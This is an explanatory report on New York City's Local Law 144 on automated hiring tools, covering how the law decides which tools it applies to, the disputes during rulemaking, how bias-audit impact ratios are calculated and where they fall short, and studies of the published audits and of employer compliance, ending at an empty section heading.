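# How New York City's Local Law 144 on automated hiring tools has worked in practice

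## Deciding whether a hiring tool is covered, and what the law then requires

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using software to screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for race and sex disparities within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results and given candidates notice. The law's terms are "automated employment decision tool" (AEDT) for the software and "bias audit" for the yearly test. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) describes the law as the first to set up third-party auditing of AI and machine-learning systems.

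The law grew out of a longer effort to regulate algorithms in the city, which began with the city government's own systems. The City Council passed it on 10 November 2021, and it became law that December without the mayor's signature. The statute is four pages long and appears first in the collection of legal texts in City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021). The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, later supplied most of the working definitions.

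DCWP published a first draft of its rules in September 2022 and a second in December. The law took effect on 1 January 2023, but DCWP had already postponed enforcement to 15 April, according to JD Supra, a publisher of legal commentary. The second draft drew 175 pages of written comments, according to a later JD Supra article. DCWP collected them in *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. The agency issued final rules in April 2023 and began enforcing the law on 5 July.

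DCWP appears not to have changed the rules since. In August 2026, its page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, listed the 2021 statute, one rule and one set of frequently asked questions. DCWP's entry on the city's rules site, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, showed no amendment in July 2026.

### What an employer has to do

An employer may use a covered tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The audit must calculate how often the tool favors each sex and racial group, then divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the results in the employment section of its website, along with the date it starts using the tool. A clearly labeled link to another site is enough. The summary must stay up for at least six months after the employer last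 uses the tool.

Local Law 144 does not require employers to take any particular action in response to an audit's results, according to the City of New York's June 2023 FAQ, though federal, state and city laws against discrimination still apply. An employer whose audit shows a wide gap between groups can therefore publish the figures, keep using the tool and still comply with Local Law 144.

The remaining duty is to give notice. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it will use an AEDT, and which job qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. It can do this by mail or email, in the job posting, or on its website. A website notice does not have to name a position, and the ten days run from when it goes up, regardless of when the job is posted. So an employer that put up a general notice in January can score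 an application as soon as it arrives in March. This largely answers a question from Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software, which had asked DCWP how ten days' notice could work for tools that score a résumé on submission. It also means that many applicants will see the notice only if they look for it.

The employer must also post what type of data the tool collects, where the data come from and how long the employer keeps them. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil rights group concerned with technology, complained to DCWP that neither the law nor the draft rules defined "job qualifications and characteristics", so a candidate might learn too little to know whether to ask for an accommodation. The final rules do not define the phrase either.

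The notice must allow a candidate "to request an alternative selection process or accommodation". The City of New York's rules require instructions for making the request, but they state that nothing in them obliges an employer to provide an alternative process, so an employer has to provide one only if another law requires it. For example, disability law may give an applicant a right to an accommodation if a disability makes a timed computer game unworkable. The employer can refuse a request from an applicant who would simply prefer a human reader.

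The audit requirement applies if the job is at a New York City office at least part of the time, if a fully remote job is associated with an office in the city, or if an employment agency using the tool is located there. The notice requirement depends on where the candidate lives. If a New Jersey resident applies for a job in Manhattan, the employer needs an audit but doesn't have to notify that applicant.

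### The coverage test

These duties apply only if the tool is an AEDT. A tool must meet three conditions to count as one under the City of New York's rules.

To be covered, a tool must use machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or artificial intelligence. The rules define these as techniques that generate a prediction or classification, and for which a computer at least partly identifies the inputs, their relative importance and, if applicable, other parameters, in order to improve accuracy. A résumé scorer fitted to past hiring records meets this condition because software worked out how much a degree or a previous job title should count, but a checklist with weights that a manager typed in does not. Groves and colleagues point out that this excludes even deliberately discriminatory weights if a person set them by hand. They also write that the definition narrows the law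 to deep learning, which seems too strong because a computer also sets the weights in an ordinary regression.

An automated employment decision tool must produce a "simplified output", such as a score, tag, ranking or recommendation. Software that transcribes interviews or converts résumés from PDFs does not do this. The statute also lists some tools that are not covered, including spreadsheets, calculators and junk email filters.

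The law covers a tool only if an employer uses it to screen people for hiring or promotion. Screening at any stage counts, including a first pass through résumés. But the people screened must be employees being considered for promotion or people who have applied for a specific position. The law therefore doesn't cover searching a résumé bank or using software to choose whom to invite to apply. The Center for Democracy and Technology objected that software that targets job advertisements can discriminate by determining who hears about a job.

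**The influence.** The tool must "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion, and most of the argument about the law concerns this phrase. DCWP gave it a closed definition. The employer has to do at least one of the following:

- rely on the tool's output alone, with no other factor considered;
- use the output as one criterion among several and give it more weight than any other;
- use the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions.

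Suppose two employers buy the same product, which scores résumés from 0 to 100. Each employer's staff also give every applicant three marks out of 100. The employer combines these marks with the product's score and interviews everyone whose weighted total reaches 70.

| Criterion | First employer | Second employer |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé score from the tool | 40% | 25% |
| Recruiter's reading of the résumé | 20% | 25% |
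| Work sample | 20% | 25% |
| Relevant experience | 20% | 25% |

The same software can be covered at one employer and not at another. If an employer gives the software's score more weight than any other criterion, the product is an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) and all the law's duties apply. An employer that weighs the score equally with its other criteria doesn't have to commission an audit, publish a summary or give notice.

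A candidate with 75 on each of the three staff marks and 40 from the tool would total 61 at the first employer and 66.25 at the second, and both would reject them. If the tool had given 65, the totals would be 71 and 72.5, and both would offer an interview. The tool's score decides the outcome at both employers, but the law covers only the first employer's use of it.

The second employer's use of its tool could easily become covered, though. If its recruiters get busy and stop opening résumés that score below 50, the employer is relying on the score alone for those applicants. On a plain reading of the rule, that use is covered, and DCWP's example of a tool that needs an audit is one that screens résumés early in the process.

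The weighting clause also compares the score with each other criterion separately, not with their sum. Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of data and automation, asked DCWP whether a score weighted at 49 percent would be exempt, and whether one weighted at 20 percent would be covered if eight other factors had 10 percent each. Read literally, the clause covers the 20 percent score because it outweighs each of the other factors, but exempts the 49 percent score if a single other criterion has the remaining 51 percent. The institute also asked how DCWP would get a reliable account of the weights from employers, many of whom have never written any down.

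### Employers, vendors and auditors

The law places duties on employers and employment agencies. The vendor that built the tool has none, according to the City of New York's FAQ. Groves and colleagues attribute this choice mainly to the limits of the city's jurisdiction, since few developers of hiring software are likely to have their legal home in New York City. Employment law also tends to regulate the moment of hiring or firing, and employers make those decisions.

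An employer must therefore produce an audit of software it did not build and often cannot inspect. The vendor may hold the data. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors resisted sharing it and that non-disclosure agreements made it harder to get. One said that getting vendors to cooperate was among the biggest obstacles to compliance.

A vendor may still commission an audit of its own product, using data pooled from several customers. An employer can rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. ADP, a payroll and human resources company that supplies such tools, welcomed this in its comments to DCWP, because separate audits for every customer would have burdened small businesses. CDT worried that pooled figures can hide what a tool does at a particular employer.

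Who may conduct the audit changed during the rule-making. The first draft excluded only people involved in using or developing the tool, so a separate department of the same company could have qualified. The final rules of the City of New York disqualify anyone who:

- is or was involved in using, developing or distributing the tool;
- has an employment relationship, at any point during the audit, with the vendor or with an employer that uses or wants to use the tool;
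- has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in any of those companies during the audit.

ADP and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce both asked DCWP to go back to the first draft. ADP argued that in-house experts know the systems best and that the market for outside AI auditors was still young. The Chamber added that no universal standards or certifications existed for outside auditors, so hiring one did not guarantee quality. The Chamber's point is fair, and the final rules did not fix the problem, since DCWP does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. ForHumanity, a charity that writes audit criteria for AI systems, wanted DCWP to adopt the definitions of independence already used in financial auditing.

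In practice, it has been unclear who counts as an independent auditor. Groves and colleagues found that some employers had early audits done in-house because they thought another department counted as independent, but the final rules plainly exclude this. Some auditors sold help with fixing the problems they found, while others thought that advising a client ended their independence. American financial law forbids auditors from selling certain other services to audit clients, but Local Law 144 has no such ban. Its rules also don't mention the audit fee, which two interviewees thought could itself strain independence.

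### The dispute over scope

Employers' groups wanted a narrow law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked DCWP to delete the clauses on weighting and overruling, which would have limited the law to tools that an employer relies on without considering any other factor. It also wanted an exemption for software that searches résumés for skills or experience. It argued that employers faced a labor shortage, and that automated tools let them consider more applicants than staff could review and helped them avoid unconscious bias. ADP was satisfied with DCWP's approach, because it thought the law should cover tools that are the primary factor in a decision but not "supplemental uses" of machine learning.

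Auditors replied that employers nearly always use these tools as a supplement. BABL AI, an auditing firm, told DCWP that in its experience employers very rarely use a tool in any of the three ways the rules describe. It gave the example of interview software that shows a recruiter a computed personality score, with the candidate's other information on the same screen or a click away. The employer can then claim that the score is not the only factor, is not the main one and is not used to overrule anyone. BABL AI wanted the whole definition removed, arguing that employers buy these tools because they expect substantial assistance from them. ForHumanity reported that vendors were already using the draft wording to avoid the law. Both organizations have a stake in a broad law, most obviously BABL AI, which sells audits. Their description of how employers use the tools is still hard to dismiss,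 because ADP assumed much the same in defending supplemental uses.

Civil rights and worker advocates were more concerned with evasion. CDT warned that an employer could escape the law by labeling a tool's output a recommendation and having staff rubber-stamp it. It proposed covering any tool whose output is "an important or significant factor" in the decision. Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, told DCWP that employers would describe every decision as a holistic inquiry in which no factor dominates, and that violations would be difficult to uncover and even harder to prove. AHEAD, a coalition of local civil rights and community groups, wrote to the mayor that the law required only transparency from employers, and asked what they were so eager to hide. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* warned that most job seekers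 scored by an algorithm would get no protection.

The first draft covered outputs used to "overrule or modify" other conclusions. In December 2022 DCWP deleted "or modify", saying it wanted to keep the definition focused, and the deletion drew particular anger. If a recruiter ranks an applicant third and the tool's score moves the applicant down to eighth, with everyone on the list still in the running, the score has modified the recruiter's conclusion but arguably not overruled it.

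In the final rules, DCWP rejected the deletions the Chamber wanted on influence and did not restore "or modify", so neither side got what it wanted. It did widen the condition on technique. The drafts had required that a tool's inputs and parameters be refined through cross-validation or with training and testing data, two standard ways of checking a statistical model. DCWP dropped that requirement.

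The best evidence on how the definition worked in practice comes from Groves and colleagues, who sent 42 invitations and interviewed 17 auditors and other practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. The interviewees mostly approved of the law's aims but thought it was a poor way to audit hiring tools. One compared the law to a first pancake, always awful but necessary for the ones that follow. Groves and colleagues concluded that employers have almost total discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools, and that job seekers have no formal way to challenge the decision. Examining the software is not enough to settle the question, because coverage depends on how people inside the company use its output. An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website therefore cannot tell whether the employer broke the law, a condition that researchers call null compliance.

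The study calls for some caution because its account of why companies judge themselves exempt comes second-hand, from auditors. Some auditors with published audits declined to take part, and Jacob Metcalf, who co-wrote the study, had also signed Data & Society's comment to DCWP.

Groves and colleagues also blame industry lobbying for the narrow scope, and describe the "substantially assist" language as a last-minute addition. The dates do not support the second claim. That phrase was in the statute the Council passed in 2021, and the three-way definition was in DCWP's first draft. Only the deletion of "or modify" came late. Their claim about lobbying is better supported. They read 46 public comments and found that vendors pressed for narrower definitions and labor unions were barely represented. Interviewees who knew the drafting process also described pressure from AI vendors and large employers.

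### Why the audit leaves out age and disability

The statute ties the audit to the categories in the federal workforce report that employers file with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). That report records sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, so the mandatory calculations don't cover age or disability. The Council did not forbid a wider audit, since under the statute testing "shall include but not be limited to" the report's categories. DCWP could perhaps have required more, but in its rules it kept to the federal list, noting that the calculations were consistent with the EEOC's guidelines on employee selection.

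There are practical reasons for this. Data & Society wanted more categories, but acknowledged in its comment to DCWP that employers almost universally collect the federal ones and that everyone understands them. The Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy organization, noted that disability, religion and sexual orientation are hard to estimate from limited information, and that people may not want to disclose them to an employer. Auditors cannot compare groups without data on who belongs to them. This explains the omission of disability better than the omission of age, which is less awkward to record.

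Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University computer scientist who took part in the deliberations before the law passed, told DCWP that age discrimination was the most prominent theme in readers' responses to an article she had co-written on hiring technology. She also said the rule-making had given disability no attention. Data & Society cited a test by journalists in which a commercial personality tool changed its results when candidates wore glasses or a headscarf. A tool could penalize candidates for wearing either and still show equal rates for each sex and race in its bias audit.

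Stoyanovich's larger complaint was that the audit does not test whether a tool works. She and her colleagues had tested two products that infer personality from application materials. One, Crystal, frequently produced different profiles for the same résumé depending on whether it was a PDF or plain text. If such errors fall evenly across sexes and races, the required calculations will not reveal them.

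## Calculating a bias audit and reading the published ones

A bias audit rests on three figures, which DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines:

- **Selection rate** = people in the group whom the tool moves forward, or places in a given class ÷ everyone in the group who applied
- **Scoring rate** = people in the group who score above the median of the whole sample ÷ everyone in the group whom the tool scored
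- **Impact ratio** = the group's rate ÷ the rate of the group with the highest rate

Auditors calculate selection rates for tools that select or classify people, and scoring rates for tools that score them. If a tool sorts applicants into classes, such as leadership styles, auditors calculate selection rates for each class.

Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and the tool moves 120 of the men and 75 of the women forward. The selection rates are 30 percent and 25 percent, so the impact ratio for women is 25 ÷ 30, or 0.83. Men have the highest rate, so their ratio is 1.00.

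The auditor has to calculate impact ratios for sex, race and ethnicity, and every combination of the two. With two sexes and seven racial and ethnic groups, a full audit of one tool has 23 ratios. The combinations matter because a tool can select women and Black applicants at tolerable rates overall and still reject most Black women.

An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. An auditor might do so because a single selection can noticeably change a small group's ratio. In an example under *Bias Audit* in the Rules of the City of New York, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The published summary must still give the auditor's reason for the exclusion, the number of applicants in the group and their rate, so a reader can work out the missing ratio.

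In July 2026, the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing the EEO-1, the federal workforce report that supplies the categories, so DCWP may have to rewrite its definition of them.

### No ratio fails the audit

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so even a very low one is allowed. In DCWP's worked example of a tool that scores "culture fit", Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33.

Most readers instead apply the four-fifths rule from federal guidelines issued in 1978. Under that rule, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. The women in the example above pass with a ratio of 0.83, but if the tool had selected 71 of them instead of 75, the ratio would have been 0.79 and they would have fallen short. The EEOC has called the test "merely a rule of thumb", and a low ratio doesn't by itself show that an employer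 broke discrimination law.

The EEOC may also rescind much of the federal guidelines. According to National Law Review, the agency's July 2026 agenda projected a final rule in November that would take effect in January 2027 and would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines. In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Rescission would not change the city's formulas, which are in the city's own rules.

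### Whose data the auditor uses

A bias audit uses historical data by default, meaning records from the tool's real use on applicants or employees. When employers pool their records for a joint audit, DCWP sets no minimum share that each must contribute. They don't have to be hiring for the same type of job, according to DCWP's FAQ. An audit may cover only certain regions or time periods, but it should include the reason.

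The rules define test data as any data that are not historical data, and allow their use only when there are too few historical records for a "statistically significant" audit. But DCWP has not defined statistical significance for this purpose, and its only requirement for test data is that the summary explain where they came from. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that different ways of constructing test data could produce very different results for the same tool. They argue that auditors should at minimum be able to run inputs of their own choosing through a system, a right the city's rules do not give them.

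DCWP also forbids auditors to guess an applicant's sex or race from other information. Cen and Alur note that an employer that never asked applicants about demographics may therefore have no usable historical data, even if it has plenty of applicants. It then has to use test data.

At least one published audit has used inferred sex and race labels. In July 2024, BABL AI audited a plagiarism detector sold by HackerRank, a company that makes coding tests for job applicants. No self-declared labels were available, so the data had inferred ones, and the auditor noted that this probably made it test data. That fits the definition in the rules, but it leaves the ban on inferred labels with very little effect.

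### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (2025), by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, is the most thorough study of the results. The researchers collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, which took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public list. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. The reports came from 31 employers and vendors, and 11 auditors produced them. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which had already criticized the law's audits as incomplete, but the team published its data and code so others can check the work.

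In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, though most of the reported ratios were above 0.8. An audit had up to 23 ratios, and a single low one for a small group was enough to include it in the 53 percent. When Gerchick and colleagues treated each breakdown of a tool's results as a separate set, 23 percent of the sets had a ratio below 0.8. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women alone. In 41 percent of the low results, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four-fifths of the rate for white applicants, and the rest showed no clear pattern.

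54 percent of the audits reported a ratio above 1, which should be impossible because the highest rate is always the denominator. Most of these audits were by DCI Consulting Group, on tools made by HireVue, which sells interview and assessment software. Because of how DCI aggregated the data, it sometimes compared groups with one that did not have the highest rate. This error can hide a low ratio. If an audit lists one group at 1.2 and another at 0.9, dividing by the correct group's rate lowers the 0.9 to 0.75.

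Three-quarters of the reports used historical data and 16 percent used test data. The researchers couldn't tell which kind the other 9 percent used. Some of the test data were close to worthless. In one case the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the audit measured the generator and not the hiring tool. Another test set produced exactly equal selection rates for every group.

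Gerchick and colleagues also found identical results under different employers' names, which they call silent duplicates. Reports on HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to share some underlying analyses. The employers may have legitimately pooled their data, which the rules allow, but an applicant reading Pfizer's audit cannot tell how much of it concerns Pfizer.

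The law calls for a new audit every year, but the researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers may have stopped using the tool, and the search may have missed some reports. Some of the new reports seemed to draw on data from the same period as the old ones. Some employers and auditors posted the new report at the old web address, replacing the earlier report.

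In 86 percent of the audits, the researchers also could not find the date the employer first used the tool, which the employer must publish. They could not find the job it was used for in 62 percent. In some tables, the stated selection rate did not match the number of people selected divided by the number who applied.

Companies still drew confident conclusions from the audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", though the public version gave no applicant numbers. The auditor BABL AI said Eightfold's matching software had passed various audit standards, although demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by BABL AI that recorded a failure.

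### How much the missing applicants could change

An audit must state how many people it left out because their sex or race was unknown. In 83 percent of the audits in the study, some applicants were missing this information, and in several they outnumbered those with known details.

To see how much this matters, go back to the 400 men and 300 women, and add 100 applicants of unknown sex. Suppose all 100 are women. If the tool rejected every one of them, the women's selection rate is 75 ÷ 400, or 18.75 percent. If it selected every one, the rate is 175 ÷ 400, or 43.75 percent. Dividing by the men's 30 percent gives an impact ratio anywhere from 0.63 to 1.46. (At the top of that range it is the men who have fallen behind, with a ratio of 0.69.)

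Gerchick and colleagues did this for every ratio where the audit gave the number of missing applicants. In general form, the limits on a group's selection rate are:

- lowest = selected ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)
- highest = (selected + unknown applicants) ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

They found that 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8 if all the missing applicants belonged to whichever group was being checked, which the researchers acknowledge is unlikely. Under the milder assumption that the missing applicants have the same mix of sexes and races as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 percent. In the example, about 43 of the 100 would then be women, and their ratio would lie between 0.73 and 1.15.

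Both percentages count a ratio as possibly low if it would be low had the tool rejected every missing member of the group. That will rarely have happened, so neither percentage is an estimate of how many tools have a disparate impact. A ratio could still fall outside even the wide limits, because they hold the other groups' rates fixed. If the 100 unknown applicants were all men and the tool had selected all of them, the men's rate would rise to 44 percent and the women's ratio would drop to 0.57.

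Much of this uncertainty is avoidable. The employer knows how many of the unknown applicants its tool selected, and Gerchick and colleagues want audits to publish that number. If the tool had selected 28 of 100 unknown applicants, the women's impact ratio would be 0.86 even if all 100 were women.

### Equal at the median, unequal at the top

The scoring rate has a different problem. It checks who lands in the top half, but few employers interview half of their applicants.

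If a tool scores 50 men and 50 women, and 25 of each are above the median, both scoring rates are 50 percent and the impact ratio is 1.0. The audit would show only that ratio, even if the employer interviewed the top 20 scorers and 16 of them were men and 4 were women. The rates at that cut-off would be 32 percent for men and 8 percent for women, for a ratio of 0.25.

Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, made this criticism before DCWP finished its rules. They work at Holistic AI, which carries out bias audits. DCWP's first draft compared the groups' average scores, and the second switched to the median. Filippi and colleagues thought this was better but still inadequate. In one of their examples, two groups have the same average and median scores, but one group's scores are much more spread out. A high cut-off then favors the spread-out group and a low one favors the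 other, while both of DCWP's measures show the groups as equal.

They also tested the median on real scores for 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that had built ten models. The company passed everyone who scored above 50 out of 100. The researchers compared the ratios at that cut-off with those at the median, by sex and by ethnicity for each model, for a total of 20 comparisons. In three of them, a group's ratio fell below 0.8 at the company's cut-off but not at the median, and in one the reverse happened. In one model, for example, candidates of two or more races had a ratio of 0.85 at the median but 0.75 at the company's cut-off.

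Filippi and colleagues proposed two replacements. One averages the impact ratio over every possible cut-off, optionally giving more weight to the likelier ones. The other is the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. For Black candidates in the same model, these came to 0.74 and 0.33, so the tool met the four-fifths rule at only a third of possible cut-offs. But for candidates of two or more races the average was 0.83, which again does not reveal the gap at the company's real cut-off. If the employer has a fixed cut-off, it is better to calculate the ratio there, as Filippi and colleagues themselves say.

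### Fair in total, unfair job by job

Pooling can hide a gap in much the same way. For example, a tool might screen 100 men and 100 women for each of two jobs.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 50 | 30 | 0.6 (women) |
| Job B | 30 | 50 | 0.6 (men) |
| Both jobs together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

The tool falls well short of four-fifths for both jobs, but an audit that adds them together finds nothing at all.

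There is good evidence that something like this happens in practice. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, using data from December 2018 to December 2022. All the applications went through pymetrics, a vendor that has applicants play online games and recommends some of them based on how they play. Pymetrics could not veto the research.

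Across all positions combined, the tool recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, and no racial group's ratio fell below the 0.8 threshold. The researchers then checked each position separately, counting a disparate impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. They found a disparate impact against Black applicants in 10.6 percent of the positions they could test, and against Asian applicants in 5.3 percent. About 26 percent of Black applicants' applications went to positions with a disparate impact against them. If the tool had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most favored group, it would have recommended another 11,513 of their applications.

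This study doesn't measure how Local Law 144 has worked. Its data end before enforcement began, cover applicants around the world, and come from one vendor whose games may not behave like a résumé scorer. Bommasani and colleagues also don't know whom the employers hired. But they found gaps even though pymetrics says it tries to remove bias from each model it builds.

They mainly advise regulators and auditors to measure disparate impact position by position. They criticize DCWP's worked example for appearing to merge data from several employers into one table. They also want agencies to obtain data from vendors and track how many employers depend on the same vendor, and they ask legislators to consider giving researchers a right of access. One reason is that 4 percent of people who applied to ten positions were not recommended for any of them, which is more than chance would predict and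 is a harm that comparing groups would not reveal.

Following the advice on positions leaves fewer applicants in each calculation. Bommasani and colleagues required at least 30 applicants of known race per position, and could test only 772 of the 1,746 positions for a disparate impact on Black applicants. At a small employer, most jobs would never reach 30. An auditor could report a pooled table for all applicants and separate tables for jobs with enough applicants.

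### What auditors and researchers would change

Some auditors want stricter rules than the ones they work under. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) of Eticas.ai, which sells auditing software, propose limiting audit data to the past 12 months and requiring records from hiring relevant to New York. They suspected that the data in some published audits came from elsewhere, based on the population figures. They also want the regulator to rerun a small share of audits in depth, since auditors mostly have to trust the data their clients give them. This last proposal seems the most useful, because better formulas would not catch an employer that supplies misleading records.

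They also want to abolish the 2 percent exclusion because it drops the groups a tool is most likely to harm. They have a point that it leaves out small groups, such as Native American women, who make up about 0.1 percent of the city's population. But a ratio based on 17 people varies too much to show whether a tool is biased, and limiting the data to 12 months would make such groups even smaller. Pooling several years of data for the smallest groups would help more than just publishing the ratio.

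Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations, several of which would fix problems in the calculation. Audits should report upper and lower limits for each ratio to account for missing data, measure gaps across the whole range of scores, explain how they combined the data, and cover more protected groups. Auditors should get better access to the tools and follow published guidelines when they declare a result good or bad. The remaining recommendations, on publication and oversight, are a central repository, permanent copies, a standard format, disclosure of who at the company acts on the findings, and real enforcement.

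### Reading a published audit

Despite these faults, a published audit gives outsiders numbers that few employers would otherwise release. A low ratio is the most informative result, provided that the groups are large and the data come from real use of the tool, and it is a good reason to ask the employer for results by job. A ratio close to 1 is much less informative, because pooling, the median or missing applicants could be hiding a gap.

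A reader can check parts of a published audit with a calculator. In DCWP's own example of a résumé screener, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, for a ratio of 0.84. According to a note below the tables, these figures leave out 250 people of unknown sex or race. If all 250 were Black, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, depending on how many the tool selected. If they had the same racial mix as the other applicants, it would be between 0.77 and 0.94. So even the city's model audit cannot establish that the tool meets the four-fifths rule.

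"Selected" can also mean an unfavorable outcome. HackerRank's plagiarism detector selects suspected cheats, so the group with the highest selection rate fares worst, and a low impact ratio is favorable to the group that has it.

Comparing several years is harder because many old reports are no longer available. Plum, a vendor of hiring assessments, keeps its audits for 2023, 2024 and 2025–2026 on one page. Readers can see there whether a ratio has changed, but to interpret a change they would also need to know whether the tool or the applicant pool was different.

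## Checking whether employers comply: outside studies and city enforcement

Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students searched for the documents that Local Law 144 requires employers to publish. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports what they found at 391 employers. The table shows how many bias audits and transparency notices they found. Transparency notices tell candidates that an employer will use an automated employment decision tool (AEDT).

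| Employers | Number searched | Bias audits found | Transparency notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both.

After an hour of training, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles as a determined applicant might. They viewed an average of 17 pages when looking for a notice and 19 when looking for an audit, often without success. Employers put the documents in page footers, careers FAQs and drop-down menus, among privacy notices, diversity statements and pay audits. Only 31 percent of the documents that students flagged as possible audits were audits. The law requires employers that use an AEDT to say so, but some apparent notices said that the company did not use one, or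 did not rely on one alone.

The students may have missed some documents. They did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send by email, as the law allows. The researchers later wrote to the employers and learned of two more audits.

But the way the researchers built their list probably raised the number of audits they found. They started with 568 employers that had hired recent Cornell graduates, added the top 100 internship providers and the employers from a pilot search that summer, and removed companies far from New York. They then drew 391 at random from the remaining 511. The pilot had already found audits from 14 employers. A random draw would include about 11 of those, so more than half of the 18 audits may have come from employers already known to have published one. Excluding them would leave 7 audits among about 380 employers, or about 2 percent instead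 of 5. Because the list started with employers of Cornell graduates, the results also may not hold for warehouses or shops.

### What a missing audit means

Neither percentage is a compliance rate, because outsiders do not know how many of the 391 employers the law covers. Wright and colleagues introduced the term "null compliance" for this situation. The term describes what the public knows about an employer, not the employer's legal status.

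A half-hour search may find no audit on an employer's site because the employer doesn't use hiring software, or uses it in a way the law doesn't cover. The employer may also have posted the audit where the search would miss it, although the rules require "clear and conspicuous" posting. Less innocently, it may not have heard of the law, may have wrongly decided that it was exempt, or may be using a tool while it looks for an auditor. It may also be keeping an audit private.

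The researchers sent 387 emails asking employers to complete a survey, and 26 employers did, a response rate of about 7 percent. Of those 26, 23 replied that the law did not apply to them, and two of the other three supplied audits. An employer that knew it was breaking the law had little reason to answer.

One company told the researchers that it used AEDTs elsewhere but not for New York jobs. *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reported that some employers had avoided the tools altogether "even in the absence of enforcement". Employers can lawfully stop using the tools, but outsiders can't distinguish those that do from those that ignore the law.

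Some employers may also publish audits the law doesn't require. One employer in the study placed a long disclaimer before its audit, arguing that its tool was not an AEDT. A count of published audits can therefore include employers the law does not cover and miss some that it does.

Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any system that gives applicants a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. This would end disputes over how much weight the result carries. Outsiders still wouldn't know which employers have such a system, so the change would work better if employers also had to declare whether they use one.

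Nobody appears to have repeated the Cornell search. In the closest thing to a later count, Gerchick and colleagues had found audits for about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies by November 2024. Neither figure is a compliance rate, and because the search methods differed, comparing the two cannot show whether compliance rose or fell.

### Whether employers hold back bad results

The audits in the Cornell study looked very favorable. Nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. (The paper gives the share above the threshold as 96 percent, but 377 out of 386 is nearly 98 percent.) Gerchick and colleagues later reported that 53 percent of audits had at least one low ratio, which is consistent with this result because it counts audits rather than individual ratios.

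Wright and colleagues suspect that employers with bad results tend not to publish them. Posting a ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue the employer for discrimination, and when Wright and colleagues wrote, no federal body had promised to protect employers that disclosed such results under a local law. An employer risks a city fine if it posts nothing, but only if someone notices, so a lawyer could reasonably advise a client not to publish. Federal enforcement has weakened since, though applicants can still bring their own lawsuits.

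Some direct evidence comes from auditors, several of whom told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for audits of tools the law covered and then declined to publish them. The auditors also thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have impact ratios below four-fifths, which is hard to reconcile with nine low ratios out of 386.

One employer also took down an audit before the students began searching. An archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. The employer did not respond to the researchers and may have stopped using the tool. But if it used the tool after enforcement began in July 2023, the rules required it to keep the summary up until at least January 2024.

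This evidence doesn't prove that employers publish selectively on a large scale, because pooling results across jobs could produce much the same pattern. In the pymetrics data, for example, gaps at particular positions did not show up in the combined ratios. If employers mostly publish averages across many jobs, most published ratios will be high even if every employer publishes. Auditors also used the 2 percent exclusion to leave out a fifth of the ratios in the Cornell study, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

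The auditors' accounts of withheld reports are stronger evidence than the ratios, but they are second-hand and concern unnamed clients. Someone would have to see the unpublished audits to find out how common withholding is, and DCWP is the obvious agency to request them.

### Complaints and penalties

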